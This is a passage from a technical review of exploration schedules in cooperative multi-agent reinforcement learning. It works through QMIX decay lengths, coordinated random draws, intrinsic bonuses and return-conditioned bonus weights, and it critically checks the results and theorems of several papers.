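During training, λ rises when the classifier recognises agents more easily than its recent average, and falls when recognition gets harder. Although this rule does not explicitly depend on the stage of training, exploration moved from individual to collective in one run on the corridor scenario, where some units have to draw enemies away while others attack. At step 300,000, the agents still visited only a small region. λ peaked around step 1.5 million, when the agents ranged widely and their paths were largely intertwined, and it turned negative after step 2 million. By step 3.5 million, the agents started each episode close together and then separated.

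This is the order proposed in the case for individual experience, and here it emerged without anyone prescribing it. AIR also outperformed every other tested method in five of six StarCraft scenarios. When Zhou and colleagues kept λ always positive or always negative, performance was much worse in both scenarios they tried. The agents evidently needed both kinds of exploration, but we don't know whether they needed them in that order, because no variant began with collective exploration and later switched to individual exploration.

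### Tasks that need several agents at once

Individual experience is least useful when no agent can earn a reward alone. Aydeniz, Loftin and Tumer (2026) studied this case in *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration*, using simulated rovers that search for points of interest. A point earns a reward only if a minimum number of rovers, called the coupling factor, observe it at the same time. The team receives its reward at the end of a 50-step episode.

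The researchers compared two kinds of intrinsic bonus. The local entropy bonus is ln(d + 1), where d is the distance between the rover's current observation and one of its nearest earlier observations in the episode. It rewards a rover for being somewhere new to it, whatever the other rovers are doing.

The counterfactual bonus takes the team into account. It compares the rover's new observation with its previous one, as if the rover had stood still while its teammates moved on. For each of the two, the algorithm finds similar moments in a memory of the whole team's observations and uses them to estimate how likely the rover's observation is given those of its teammates. The stated aim is to reward observations that fit the team's joint behaviour, but the published algorithm reverses the sign of the difference between the two estimates before using it as a reward. The largest bonuses therefore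 go to observations that are less likely than the previous one, which makes it harder to explain why the bonus works.

| Task | Local entropy bonus alone | Counterfactual bonus alone | Both bonuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two points of interest; 6, 8 or 10 rovers; coupling factor 3, 4 or 5 | Moderate rewards | Higher rewards at every coupling factor | Faster learning, mainly early in training |
| One point of interest; 3 to 6 rovers, all of them needed | Failure to observe the point | High rewards | A smaller further gain |

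These results are averages over ten runs. Aydeniz and colleagues also tried five weights for the local bonus in the mixture. A weight of 0.5 worked best in tasks where local entropy alone had done moderately well, and 0.1, the lowest they tried, worked best where local entropy alone had failed. So the more a task depends on simultaneous action, the less individual novelty contributes. The early benefit in the easier tasks suggests starting with a high weight for the local bonus and lowering it over time, but the researchers didn't report testing this.

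### Exploring joint actions together

Late in training, partners' behaviour is finally worth learning about, but agents that explore independently reach few new joint actions. Under ε-greedy exploration with m actions per agent, an agent takes a particular non-greedy action with probability ε/m, so N agents take a particular joint action that none of them favours with probability (ε/m)^N. For three agents with five actions each and ε = 0.1, this is 0.02³ = 0.000008. Joint actions in which fewer agents deviate from their greedy choice occur far more often.

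| Agents that must leave their greedy action | Probability of one particular joint action | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 × 0.92² ≈ 0.017 | 59 steps |
| 2 | 0.02² × 0.92 ≈ 0.00037 | 2,700 steps |
| 3 | 0.02³ = 0.000008 | 125,000 steps |

When ε is low, most of the changes the agents test involve only one of them switching actions. In the climbing game, such changes are enough to get from (C, C) to (B, B), but to move from there to (A, A), both agents must switch at the same time.

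Simultaneous changes are common only early in training, when exploration rates are high. If the same three agents repeatedly face a single decision and lower ε linearly from 1 to 0.05 over 50,000 steps, a given joint action that none of them favours should occur about 105 times, with half of those in the first 8,400 steps. Over the next 50,000 steps, with ε held at 0.05, the expected number of occurrences is 0.05. The agents sample joint actions most widely while they are all acting at random, which is also when one good joint result has the least effect on an average.

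Agents can avoid this by coordinating their random draws. In *Kant-Q* (Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari, 2026), all agents agree on a random seed before play. Their random number generators then produce the same sequence, so they all take the same random action at every step without exchanging messages. Each joint action in which everyone acts alike now has probability 1/m, or 0.2 with five actions, however many agents there are.

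They tested this in a simulated fishery, where each agent asks for one of eight catch sizes every month and the lake collapses if the agents take too much. With five agents drawing independently at ε = 0.5, the probability that all of them pick a given unfavoured catch size on the same step is (0.5/8)^5, or about one in a million, and training lasted a million steps. After training, the lake lasted 5.4 of 12 months on average with these agents, and each caught 50 tons. With a shared seed, the lake lasted all 12 months and each agent caught 120 tons. The result was the same with 200 agents. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of a shared seed, because Kant-Q learns only from steps on which all agents act alike and so depends on such matches more than an ordinary learner does.

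Because every action is random under the shared seed, the agents explore for a fixed number of steps and then switch to greedy actions, with no gradual decay. The method never tries joint actions in which agents do different things. For three agents with five actions each, it covers 5 of the 125 joint actions, so it is no use to a team that needs one member to distract an enemy while the others attack.

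A shared random number generator could cover all 125 joint actions. The agents would use it to decide together whether to explore and, if so, to draw a joint action, with each agent playing its part. A joint action in which no agent plays its currently favoured action would then come up with probability ε/m^N, or 0.0008 at ε = 0.1, a hundred times as often as with independent draws. The agents would also disturb one another less, because all three would explore on the same 10% of steps, whereas with independent draws at least one explores on 27% of steps.

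Agents that share a goal can explore more efficiently than by random draws, because they can aim for what the team has tried least. Liu and colleagues analyse a two-player game with M joint actions. Players who always choose the least-tried joint action see all M in M steps, while players who choose uniformly at random need M(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/M) steps on average, which grows like M ln M. For two players with five actions each, M is 25, so the first method takes 25 steps and the second takes about 95 on average. ε-greedy exploration is much slower than either. At ε = 0.1, the same two players would need about 8,500 steps, because 16 of the 25 joint actions require both to leave their greedy action at once.

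In longer tasks, Liu and colleagues use a rarely visited state as the shared goal. Their method, CMAE, trains separate exploration policies that earn a bonus when the team reaches that state. The share of steps taken with these policies falls linearly to zero over training. To find rare states, CMAE first counts the values of single state variables, then those of combinations. This matters in a task where two agents must push a heavy box together across a 15×15 grid. The agents and the box can be arranged in about 11 million ways, but the reward depends only on which of 225 positions the box is in.

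When agents were rewarded only for completing the task, CMAE solved this task and two other grid tasks in all five runs within 3 million steps. Q-learning solved none of them with either ε-greedy exploration or a novelty bonus. In two StarCraft scenarios with similarly rare rewards, CMAE won 48% and 44% of battles, though results varied widely between runs. QMIX with a novelty bonus won 12% and 20%. When Liu and colleagues added intermediate rewards, simpler exploration did about as well as CMAE in the box-pushing task and the StarCraft scenarios, but CMAE still did clearly better in the other two grid tasks.

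In the first of those StarCraft scenarios, CMAE's win rate fell from 48% to 9% when it explored the full state space from the start, so most of its success depended on starting with a few variables. Outside the matrix game, Liu and colleagues didn't test a version in which each agent pursues its own goal, so the contribution of sharing goals there is unknown. In a third scenario, the only winning strategy is to scatter five enemies and fight them one by one. Without intermediate rewards, no method, including CMAE, won a test battle there.

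## Setting the length of the decay and the final rate

Many researchers start from the exploration schedule of QMIX, a standard baseline for cooperative learning. The schedule lowers the exploration rate linearly from 1 to 0.05 over 50,000 steps, so in a StarCraft run of 2 million steps, the agents spend nearly all of training at the final rate.

### What each number does

Starting the exploration rate at 1 keeps the first data independent of the untrained network. That network ranks actions arbitrarily, so at a low starting rate the agents would mostly repeat the actions it ranked highest.

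Exploration during the decay and exploration at the final rate provide different kinds of trials. Suppose each agent has ten actions, and an improvement requires k agents to each take one particular action they don't currently favour, all at the same step. At exploration rate ε, this happens with probability (ε/10)^k. The table gives the expected number of times it happens.

| Agents that must deviate together | During a 50,000-step decay | During the next 1.95 million steps at 0.05 | During a 500,000-step decay |
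|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,600 | 9,800 | 26,000 |
| 2 | 175 | 49 | 1,750 |
| 3 | 13 | 0.2 | 130 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.001 | 11 |

With the default schedule, most trials in which a single agent deviates happen at the floor, while nearly all trials in which three or more deviate together happen during the decay. Making the decay ten times longer allows exploration of combinations with about one more agent, because a given four-agent combination then comes up about as often as a given three-agent combination did before. These counts cover all situations in the game, but a combination usually has to occur in the right situation to be useful, so useful trials are rarer.

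The 50,000 steps are environment steps, which are a poor measure of how much the agents have learned by the end of the decay. QMIX makes one gradient update per episode, which here is one battle. It calculates the value of the next state with a target network, an older copy of the value network that is refreshed every 200 episodes. At 53 steps per battle, the decay lasts about 940 battles, enough for 940 updates and four refreshes. Each refresh lets information about a reward travel roughly one step further back in time. When exploration reaches its floor, the agents have therefore probably learned about rewards a few steps ahead, but little about how an opening move affects the end of the battle.

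At a floor of 0.05, each agent makes two or three random draws per battle. In a team of six, at least one agent draws at random on 26% of steps. Researchers switch exploration off for test battles, so these draws affect the reported win rate only through what the agents learn from them. The floor has to be low enough for joint attempts to remain worthwhile. In the joining game, that means below roughly 1.4/(n − 1) for n agents. But in some games, learning settles only if exploration stays above a minimum.

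### Direct tests of a longer decay

In *Rethinking the Implementation Tricks and Monotonicity Constraint in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Harding and colleagues (2021) varied QMIX's settings on the StarCraft benchmark and compared median win rates over five runs. Lengthening the decay from 100,000 to 500,000 steps raised the win rate by 38% on 6h_vs_8z and 23% on 3s5z_vs_3s6z, but training collapsed when the decay lasted 1,000,000 steps.

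They don't say whether these gains are relative or in percentage points, but points are much more likely. They also report that a different optimiser raised the win rate on corridor by 100%, which can't be a relative increase because they list win rates there of 0% for standard QMIX and 100% for the tuned version.

After tuning every setting for each map, Hu and colleagues reached a 93% win rate on both 6h_vs_8z and 3s5z_vs_3s6z, where standard QMIX had won 0% and 3%. The longer decay explains only part of this improvement, because they also changed the optimiser, the learning targets and, on one map, the network size. They tried only three decay lengths, so the best length could be well below or well above 500,000 steps.

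A year earlier, *Weighted QMIX* (Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues, 2020) had compared the default decay with one of 1,000,000 steps. The comparison covered standard QMIX and two versions of the paper's own method, which gives less weight to errors on joint actions that are unlikely to be the best. The two studies' results only partly agree.

| Map | Study | Decay lengths compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
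| 6h_vs_8z | Hu and colleagues | 100,000 and 500,000 | Standard QMIX gained 38 points with the longer decay |
| 6h_vs_8z | Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues | 50,000 and 1,000,000 | The task required the longer decay, and only Weighted QMIX found a good policy |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | Hu and colleagues | 100,000 and 500,000 | Standard QMIX gained 23 points with the longer decay |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues | 50,000 and 1,000,000 | The longer decay helped no method |
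| corridor | Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues | 50,000 and 1,000,000 | Only standard QMIX with the longer decay won any battles |
| bane_vs_bane | Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues | 50,000 and 1,000,000 | Weighted QMIX solved the task with either decay, but standard QMIX did not |

Both studies found that the agents needed more exploration on 6h_vs_8z. This fits the tests of self-motivated exploration, in which standard QMIX improved on that map with a higher final exploration rate. The two studies' findings differ on 3s5z_vs_3s6z.

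Part of the disagreement may come from how they count time. Hu and colleagues collected data from eight battles in parallel and updated the network once per batch, so they made about an eighth as many updates in a given number of steps as a program that runs one battle at a time. Measured by updates, their 500,000-step decay is equivalent to about 62,500 steps of ordinary QMIX training, which is close to the default, and their 100,000-step decay to only 12,500. The longer decay may have helped partly because the shorter one ended after too few updates. This difference in update frequency alone can make a decay length copied from another project wrong by a factor of eight.

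The size of the replay memory matters too. Hu and colleagues found learning more stable with a memory of 5,000 episodes than with one of 20,000, and one reason they give is that experience goes out of date faster with several agents. A large memory also stretches the schedule. If the memory holds the last M steps and exploration falls linearly from 1 to 0.05 over T steps, then once the memory is full, the average exploration rate in the stored data exceeds the current rate by

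0.95 · M / (2T)

until the decay ends. At 53 steps per battle, 5,000 episodes are 265,000 steps. At the end of a 500,000-step decay, the agents explore at a rate of 0.05, but the network trains on data with an average rate of 0.30. With 20,000 episodes, the memory would still contain everything since the start of training, with an average rate of 0.53. The last data from the decay would leave the smaller memory at step 765,000 and the larger one around step 1.56 million.

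### Why more exploration can hurt QMIX

Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues call QMIX "particularly brittle" under heavy exploration. When they lengthened the decay to 1,000,000 steps on two of the easier maps, 3s5z and 5m_vs_6m, both versions of Weighted QMIX clearly outperformed standard QMIX and every other method they tried. They argue that with more exploration, QMIX has to fit the values of many poor joint actions, which its mixing network cannot represent.

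The objective, as *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states it, is to minimise

Σ π(u | τ) · (Q_tot(τ, u) − Q_jt(τ, u))²

where τ is the agents' history, u is a joint action, Q_jt is the joint value that the team is trying to approximate and π(u | τ) is the probability that the agents take u. Exploration therefore does more than collect data. It also determines how much each error counts. If the network could represent every value exactly, these weights wouldn't matter in the end, but QMIX's monotonic mixing rules that out.

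Suppose two agents each have four actions. They receive 8 if both choose A, −12 if only one does and 0 if neither does. Whether A is a good choice depends on the other agent's action, so QMIX cannot fit all 16 payoffs exactly.

- **Ranking A highest:** The network gets the 8 right, but the best it can do for the other 15 joint actions is to give them all the same value, −4.8. The squared errors add up to 518.
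- **Ranking A lowest:** The network gets the nine zeros right. It cannot rate two As above a single A, so it gives all seven joint actions that involve A a value of about −9.1. The squared errors add up to 343.

Under fully random play, every joint action has equal weight, so the best fit ranks A lowest and the agents learn to avoid it. If the agents already favour A and explore at ε = 0.05, ranking A highest gives a weighted error of 0.2, compared with 27 for ranking it lowest, and it remains the better fit up to ε ≈ 0.91. But if the agents favour another action, ranking A lowest is the better fit at every exploration rate. As in the joining game, low exploration helps agents maintain good coordination but doesn't help them reach it.

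Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the problem with three actions per agent, and the calculation comes out differently in their example. Ranking A highest gives a total error of 288 and ranking it lowest gives 320, so exactly minimizing the error would lead to the correct choice. The fit they print, with −12 for two As, has an error of 400. A later experiment with almost the same payoffs shows that trained networks can still end up with such a fit, so the weights explain only part of the failure. The rest depends on where gradient descent starts and what data it receives.

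Weighted QMIX makes the weights less dependent on exploration. Its "optimistic" version gives full weight to a joint action if Q_tot underestimates it and a smaller weight α otherwise. It also trains a second network without the restriction, which supplies better targets. Both parts are necessary. Adding only the weights to QMIX made it significantly worse on 5m_vs_6m and did not improve it on 3s5z. Performance also fell considerably when α was too low.

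More exploration also has theoretical support. Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues cite an analysis by Mahajan and colleagues of a matrix game in which QMIX can fail under uniform play. With an ε-greedy policy, a lower bound on QMIX's chance of finding the best policy rises with ε, though the actual chance need not. The two effects can also coexist, because exploration helps the team encounter a good joint action but makes it harder for the network to represent one.

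### Linking the rate to the number of joint actions

A schedule that suits two agents with five actions is unlikely to suit 20 agents with 30 actions. In *Rethinking Exploration and Experience Exploitation in Value-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Borzilov, Skrynnik and Panov (2025) modify QMIX's ε-greedy policy according to the ratio of available joint actions to agents.

This ratio can change greatly within a battle. On 6h_vs_8z, each of the six agents can move in four directions, stop, or attack any enemy within range. With no enemy in range, each agent has five options, so there are 5⁶ = 15,625 joint actions, or about 2,600 per agent. With all eight in range, each has 13 options, which gives about 4.8 million joint actions, or 800,000 per agent. The ratio also grows much faster than the number of agents. It measures how many joint actions there are to try for each agent, whereas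 a rule that holds global exploration constant limits how much the agents disturb one another.

Borzilov and colleagues report that changing the ε-greedy policy was enough to match the performance of leading methods. They also trained the network on recurrent rollouts from the replay memory instead of whole episodes. With both changes, the algorithm outperformed existing methods in four of seven scenarios across three environments and remained competitive in the other three. This is good evidence that a simple exploration rule can compete with methods that train extra networks. The evidence for the ratio itself is weaker, because the ratio would have to beat a constant rate tuned just as carefully for each scenario.

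### Removing QMIX's restriction

If exploration hurts QMIX because its mixing network can't represent the results, an unrestricted network should benefit more from exploring. Hu, Cui and colleagues tested this in *Beyond Monotonicity* (2025) by letting the mixing network combine the agents' values in any way.

An unrestricted network can fit every payoff perfectly and still lead the agents to choose the wrong actions. For example, both agents may rate A lowest while the mixing network turns those two low ratings into the correct team value of 12. Agents that follow their own ratings will then never choose A. A solution is consistent if each agent's greedy action is its part of the team's best joint action, so this one is inconsistent.

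*Beyond Monotonicity* contains three theorems about games with a single state. One covers uniformly random play, under which there are infinitely many perfect fits, some of them inconsistent, and learning has no tendency to move towards the consistent ones. According to the other two, which cover a softmax policy with a temperature close to zero, consistent perfect fits are stable, while inconsistent ones are saddle points, which learning leaves after a small disturbance. If so, near-greedy exploration would correct the agents' ratings by itself.

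The instability theorem cannot be right as stated. The learner minimises a weighted sum of squared errors, which is never negative and equals zero at every perfect fit, consistent or not. Every perfect fit is therefore a lowest point of the loss, so it can't be a saddle point, where the loss falls in some direction. The proof derives this fall from differences between payoffs, but the terms that could produce it vanish when all errors are zero.

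The proof also assumes that some agent can raise the payoff by switching, on its own, to its part of the best joint action. This assumption fails in the first game the researchers tested, where the payoff is 12 if both agents play A, −12 if only one does, and 0 otherwise. If both agents play B, one that switches to A alone lowers the payoff from 0 to −12.

The experiments don't depend on the theorem. With ε-greedy exploration, the unrestricted network learned all nine payoffs of this game, and both agents rated A highest. QMIX rated A lowest, so its agents would get 0. In a second game, where the best joint action gives 12 and a safer one gives 10, the unrestricted network again found the best action, while QMIX found only the safer one. Near-greedy play may have favoured consistent solutions before the fit became perfect, when the remaining errors still affected learning. That would explain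 the results even if inconsistent perfect fits are stable.

In preliminary experiments, Hu, Cui and colleagues found that a higher exploration rate consistently improved the unrestricted version of QMIX but not the original. They give no figures for this comparison. In a separate test, they lengthened the decay from 50,000 to 500,000 steps and saw no improvement. It is unclear whether this test used the original or the unrestricted network. If it used the unrestricted one, the result conflicts with the preliminary finding.

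Their final method instead explores by adding an intrinsic bonus for unfamiliar states. The bonus's weight falls from 0.5 to 0.05 over 100,000 steps. Like SARSA, the method calculates its learning targets from the actions the agents took. In five runs per task, it outperformed QMIX and two other decomposition methods on three StarCraft maps and three football tasks. On two other StarCraft maps, it learned more slowly than QMIX but eventually did about as well.

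Without the bonus and the new targets, the unrestricted network performed very poorly on 3s5z_vs_3s6z. Adding the same bonus to ordinary QMIX tended to slow it down. Extra exploration therefore seems to help only if the rest of the algorithm can use what the agents find. The network doesn't have to be unrestricted, though, since Hu and colleagues got their 38-point gain with ordinary QMIX.

### Exploring forever while becoming greedy

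SARSA's convergence condition, called "greedy in the limit with infinite exploration," requires the agent to keep trying every action while its exploration rate decays to zero. For a single agent, a 1/t schedule can meet this condition.

With several agents, a stricter version requires the team to try every joint action infinitely often. Suppose the agents decide independently whether to explore, and ε = 1/t on the t-th visit to a state they keep visiting. Each agent keeps trying all its own actions, but the chance that two particular agents both explore on visit t is 1/t². Including the first visit, when both always explore, these chances add up to only 1.64, so the two agents can expect to explore together fewer than two times in that state, however long training lasts.

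In general, n agents that draw independently will explore together infinitely often only if the sum of εⁿ over all visits is infinite. The fastest simple decay that achieves this is

ε_t = t^(−1/n)

After a million visits, this gives an exploration rate of 0.001 for two agents, 0.06 for five and 0.25 for ten. A team of ten that followed this rule would still be exploring heavily at the end of any realistic run. QMIX's floor of 0.05 also guarantees that every joint action occurs infinitely often, but with six agents and ten actions each, a particular joint action that requires all six to deviate at once takes about 64 trillion steps on average to occur.

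The weaker version, in which each agent keeps trying its own actions, is enough for Claus and Boutilier's convergence theorem. The theorem does not establish whether the agents reach a good equilibrium or a poor one.

### How long a 1/t schedule can take

*MESA* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2024) calculates how long different exploration rules take in a simplified climbing game. Two agents have U actions each. They receive 1 if both choose one special action, 1 − δ if neither does, and 0 if only one does. When δ is small, the safe reward of 1 − δ is nearly as good as the best reward.

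The learner estimates the value of a joint action as a contribution from each agent's own action plus a term for their combination. It initially assumes that the combination terms are small, so it needs evidence to learn that the special action is good only when both agents choose it. The researchers then asked how many steps pass before the learner assigns the highest estimated value to the best joint action.

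The last column of the table applies their criterion to ten actions per agent and δ = 1/32, with equal variances for the prediction errors and the combination terms.

| Exploration rule | Minimum growth in the number of steps | Steps needed in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Uniformly random play | U²/δ | about 4,900 |
| Fixed ε, at most 0.5 | U²/(δε) | about 100,000 at ε = 0.05 |
| ε = 1/t | exponential in U²/δ | about e^5,000 |

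All three cases in the example require about 50 trials of the best joint action. Under uniform play, the agents try it once every 100 steps on average, and with a fixed ε of 0.05, they try it once every 2,000. With ε = 1/t, the expected number of trials after T steps is about ln(T)/100, so reaching 50 takes e^5,000 steps, a number with more than 2,000 digits.

The safe reward causes the difficulty. With δ = 1, avoiding the special action earns no reward, and Zhang, Liang and colleagues prove that the number of steps under uniform play no longer grows with U. The number also doesn't grow with U if both agents always pick the same random action, much as they do with a shared random seed. This works here because the best joint action is for both agents to choose the same action.

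The proof for the ε-greedy rules assumes that the pair draws a random joint action with probability ε. If each agent instead decides independently whether to explore, then at a fixed ε of 0.05 both explore on only one step in 400, and collecting 50 trials of the best joint action takes about 2 million steps instead of 100,000. With independent decisions and ε = 1/t, the expected number of such trials over an endless run is 0.016, so the pair will almost certainly never collect 50.

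QMIX's default decay gives the same pair about 175 trials even with independent draws, and the first 50 come within about 5,600 steps. The task is easier for this learner than for QMIX with a limited replay memory, because this learner never discards data and can represent every payoff. The same decision also comes up at every step. If it came up only once per 53-step battle, the whole decay would provide about three trials.

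## Letting progress set the exploration rate

Decaying exploration over a fixed number of steps works well only if every run reaches the same stage of learning at about the same time. Suppose one run needs 300,000 steps of exploration to find a winning joint plan, while another with identical settings needs 900,000. With a 500,000-step decay, the first team explores for 200,000 steps longer than necessary. The second reaches its minimum exploration rate 400,000 steps too early, and after that three or more agents rarely try a new combination together.

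A designer could instead measure how well the team is doing and reduce exploration as it improves. The measurement has to rise when the agents learn something, and ideally stay the same when they merely explore less. It has to be insensitive to a lucky batch of episodes but still respond to real improvement before training ends. It should also distinguish a team that has finished learning from one that is stuck, which is hard because both look stable.

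### A bonus that shrinks as the return grows

Oh, Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Quality-Aware Exploration Budget Allocation for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use the team's average return as the signal. Agent i trains on

r_i = r_task + β · h_i · b_i

where b_i is the agent's intrinsic bonus, β is a weight that all agents share and h_i is a weight for that agent alone. The bonus rewards an agent for reaching states that would take a long time to reach from anywhere it has been in the current episode.

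After each batch of episodes, the algorithm updates a smoothed return R̂, which starts at 0, from the batch's average return R:

R̂ ← 0.03 · R + 0.97 · R̂

It then sets the shared weight with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve between a floor and a ceiling:

β = β_min + (β_max − β_min) / (1 + exp(−κ(R_target − R̂)))

When the smoothed return R̂ equals the target return, β is halfway between its upper and lower limits. The constant κ sets how steeply β falls as R̂ rises. At κ = 0.01, the middle 90% of that fall happens while R̂ rises by about 590.

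In one of the paper's tasks, β_min is 0.1, β_max is 0.5, κ is 0.01 and the target is 400. Suppose the smoothed return R̂ is 300, so β is 0.392, and the next batch averages 500. R̂ rises only to 306 and β falls to 0.388. If the team kept averaging 500, R̂ would need about 23 batches, or 1.2 million of the task's 30 million steps, to cover half the distance from 300 to 500. One lucky batch therefore has little effect on β, but the schedule also reacts slowly to real progress.

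The weight h_i depends on how steady an agent's bonus is. From smoothed estimates of the bonus's mean μ and variance σ², the algorithm calculates a "reward signal quality" of

q_i = μ² / (μ² + σ²)

and sets h_i = 1 + λ(q_i − 0.5), limited in most tasks to between 0.1 and 2. Take λ = 3 and two agents. One has a mean bonus of 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.3, so its q is 0.8 and its h is 1.9. The other has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.4, which gives q = 0.2 and h = 0.1. At β = 0.388, their bonuses count with weights of 0.74 and 0.04.

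The idea is that an agent in open space gets a consistent bonus, while the bonus of an agent stuck in a crowd depends on what its teammates do. But the formula treats all variation as noise, including the differences between states that an agent needs to decide where to go. If the bonus were 1 in every state, q would be perfect and the bonus would get double weight, although it would give the agent no direction. If the bonus were 1 in the few places worth exploring and 0 elsewhere, and the agent visited those places on 10% of steps, q would be only 0.1 and the bonus would get the minimum weight.

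### When the feedback settles

The return affects β and β affects the return, so the two could chase each other or get stuck. Oh and colleagues prove that they settle at a single pair of values if

κ · (β_max − β_min) · S / 4 < 1

where S is the steepest rate at which the team's eventual return changes with β. The dangerous case is a team that does badly because its bonus is too large. Its low return keeps β high, which keeps its return low. The condition rules this out by requiring that β not affect the return too strongly.

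The proof assumes that each value of β leads to one eventual return, which the team nearly reaches before β changes much. This assumption removes much of the difficulty of having several learners. In the climbing game at ε = 0.05, for example, a pair can stay at a payoff of 11 or 7, depending on where it was before. The theorem also shows only that the return settles, not that it is good.

The only reported numerical check of the condition is for the combat tasks, where the left side is about 0.00005. With the settings in the worked example, S would have to be below 1,000. In that task, adding a bonus with a fixed weight of 0.1 raised the return by about 1,200, an average slope of 12,000. That slope covers weights from 0 to 0.1, just below the range the schedule uses, so it doesn't prove that the condition fails, but it makes the condition hard to take for granted.

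### Seven tasks

Oh and colleagues tested the method on seven cooperative tasks with ten runs each:

- In corridor, eight agents start on two sides of a narrow gap and have to swap sides.
- In tag, six predators chase two scripted prey.
- 3s5z and 27m are simplified StarCraft battles of 8 units against 9 and 27 against 30.
- In the other three, several agents each control part of one robot: an ant, an ant that carries a ball, and a "half-cheetah".

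The second column below is calculated from the published settings and final returns, and assumes that both use the same scale. The other columns give average returns.

| Task | β at the start and end | No bonus | Fixed β = 0.1 | Schedule only | Agent weights only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 0.49, 0.46 | −1,477 | −259 | −552 | −20 | 190 |
| Tag | 0.50, 0.15 | 3,622 | 3,542 | 3,392 | 3,823 | 4,930 |
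| 3s5z | 0.13, 0.13 | 0.542 | 0.585 | 0.582 | 0.476 | 0.591 |
| 27m | 0.40, 0.40 | 0.430 | 0.449 | 0.141 | 0.448 | 0.447 |
| Ant | 0.50, 0.05 | 1,659 | 2,509 | 2,583 | 2,577 | 2,940 |
| Ant with ball | 0.50, 0.05 | 830 | 1,540 | 1,690 | 1,342 | 1,846 |
| Half-cheetah | 0.50, 0.05 | 2,720 | 2,746 | 2,762 | 2,589 | 2,870 |

The full method had the highest average return, or was statistically tied for it, in all seven tasks. But the fixed weight matched it on corridor, 3s5z and 27m.

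On its own, the return-conditioned schedule has no clear advantage over the fixed weight on any task. Its largest lead, 150 points with the ball-carrying ant, is smaller than the standard deviation between runs of either method. In 27m it does much worse. Returns there stay below 0.5, but β only falls when returns rise by hundreds of points, so it stays at 0.40. The numerical check of the convergence condition therefore covers two tasks in which the schedule is practically constant.

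In corridor, too, β should barely move. The published settings put it at about 0.46 for a return of 190, although Oh and colleagues write that it was near its floor by the time the agents had learned to pass through the gap. Their sensitivity test fits the calculated value better than their description. Targets from 200 to 1,000 all gave positive returns, between 105 and 235, and only targets of 50 and 100 gave negative ones, of −214 and −229. They interpret the positive returns as robustness to the choice of target, but the return was 198 even with a target of 1,000, at which β never leaves its ceiling of 0.5.

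In tag and the three robot tasks, β does fall, but early. With the ant, 95% of the drop has happened by the time the smoothed return reaches about 800, less than a third of its final value. Adding the schedule to the agent weights clearly helped in these four tasks. The version without the schedule kept a high weight throughout, so lowering the weight was useful. But no version lowered β by the same amount on a timetable, so it's unclear whether the return had to trigger the reduction.

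The agent weights matter most where β is too high. In 27m, a fixed weight of 0.3 without agent weights pushed the return below 0.2, while the full method reached 0.447 with a shared weight of 0.40. The agent weights may have helped by lowering total exploration rather than by dividing it well among the agents. In this task, any agent with q below 0.32 gets an effective weight of 0.04, and giving every agent a weight of 0.1 worked equally well.

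In corridor, the return rose from −552 without agent weights (λ = 0) to 27 at λ = 1, fell to −83 at λ = 2, and rose to 190 at λ = 3. An exact version of the allocation, which can reduce an agent's weight to zero, averaged −55. Three other bonuses, based on policy entropy, prediction error and visit counts, averaged between −1,097 and −1,626 over five runs each. With these bonuses, all agents got nearly the same h, as they do with the schedule alone (−552). So most of that difference probably comes from the kind of bonus, not from the lack of variation in h.

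### A bonus weight is different from a random-action rate

β controls exploration by changing the rewards, not by making agents act at random. The algorithm calculates β after collecting a batch of episodes, applies it to the rewards in that batch and then updates the policies. The randomness in the agents' actions comes from the policies, and a small entropy bonus with a constant weight helps to preserve it.

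Lowering ε changes the agents' behaviour at the next step without changing the task, whereas lowering the bonus weight β changes the task itself. Suppose one route earns a task reward of 10 and bonuses of 1, and another earns 9 and bonuses of 4. Training favours the second route when 9 + 4β exceeds 10 + β, which happens when β is above 1/3. At β = 0.4, the agents learn to prefer the worse route, so they still take it when tested without bonuses. An ε-greedy agent can explore heavily and still rate the better route higher, as long as its partners' exploration doesn't spoil that route.

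A designer also can't simply use the return formula to set ε instead of β. At ε = 1, a team gets the same return however much it has learned, so a schedule that lowers ε only when the return rises would never lower it. The problem persists at lower rates. In the joining game, which pays off only if everyone joins, ten agents that all favour joining average −0.46 each at ε = 0.3, compared with 1 without exploration. To set ε from the return, a designer has to measure the return in separate test episodes in which the agents take only greedy actions.

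### A budget for each agent

Oh and Kim also worked on *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph-Form Guided Exploration* (Son, Jung and colleagues, 2026), which replaces the bonus weight with a budget. The goal is to maximise the agents' bonuses without letting the team's task return fall below that of its previous policy. An epigraph form rewrites such a constrained problem as a comparison between two quantities.

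Each agent's budget is the amount of bonus it should collect over an episode. At every step, the algorithm compares

- **the task advantage**, which estimates how much better the team's joint action is than its average behaviour in that state
- **the surplus**, which is the bonus the agent still expects to collect minus what remains of its budget

The agent learns from the task reward if the task advantage is lower than the surplus, and from the bonus if it is higher. Suppose the agent expects a further bonus of 2.0 and has 1.8 of its budget left, so the surplus is 0.2. It learns from the bonus after a joint action with a task advantage of 0.5, and from the task reward after one with a task advantage of −0.3.

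Son and colleagues describe this as immediate suppression of exploration when task progress is threatened, but whether the suppression is immediate depends on the budget. With a remaining budget of 3.0 instead of 1.8, the surplus is −1.0, and the agent still learns from the bonus when the task advantage is −0.3. The budget therefore determines how much task performance exploration can put at risk, so setting it well is important.

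After each batch, the algorithm considers only episodes whose task return beat a running reference. It picks the one with the largest total bonus and moves each agent's budget part of the way towards the bonus that agent collected in that episode. With an update rate of 0.3, an agent with a budget of 2 that collected 3 gets a new budget of 2.3. If no episode beat the reference, the budgets stay the same. Using the best return so far as the reference made the budgets grow too slowly, because a single lucky episode could make the reference too hard to beat.

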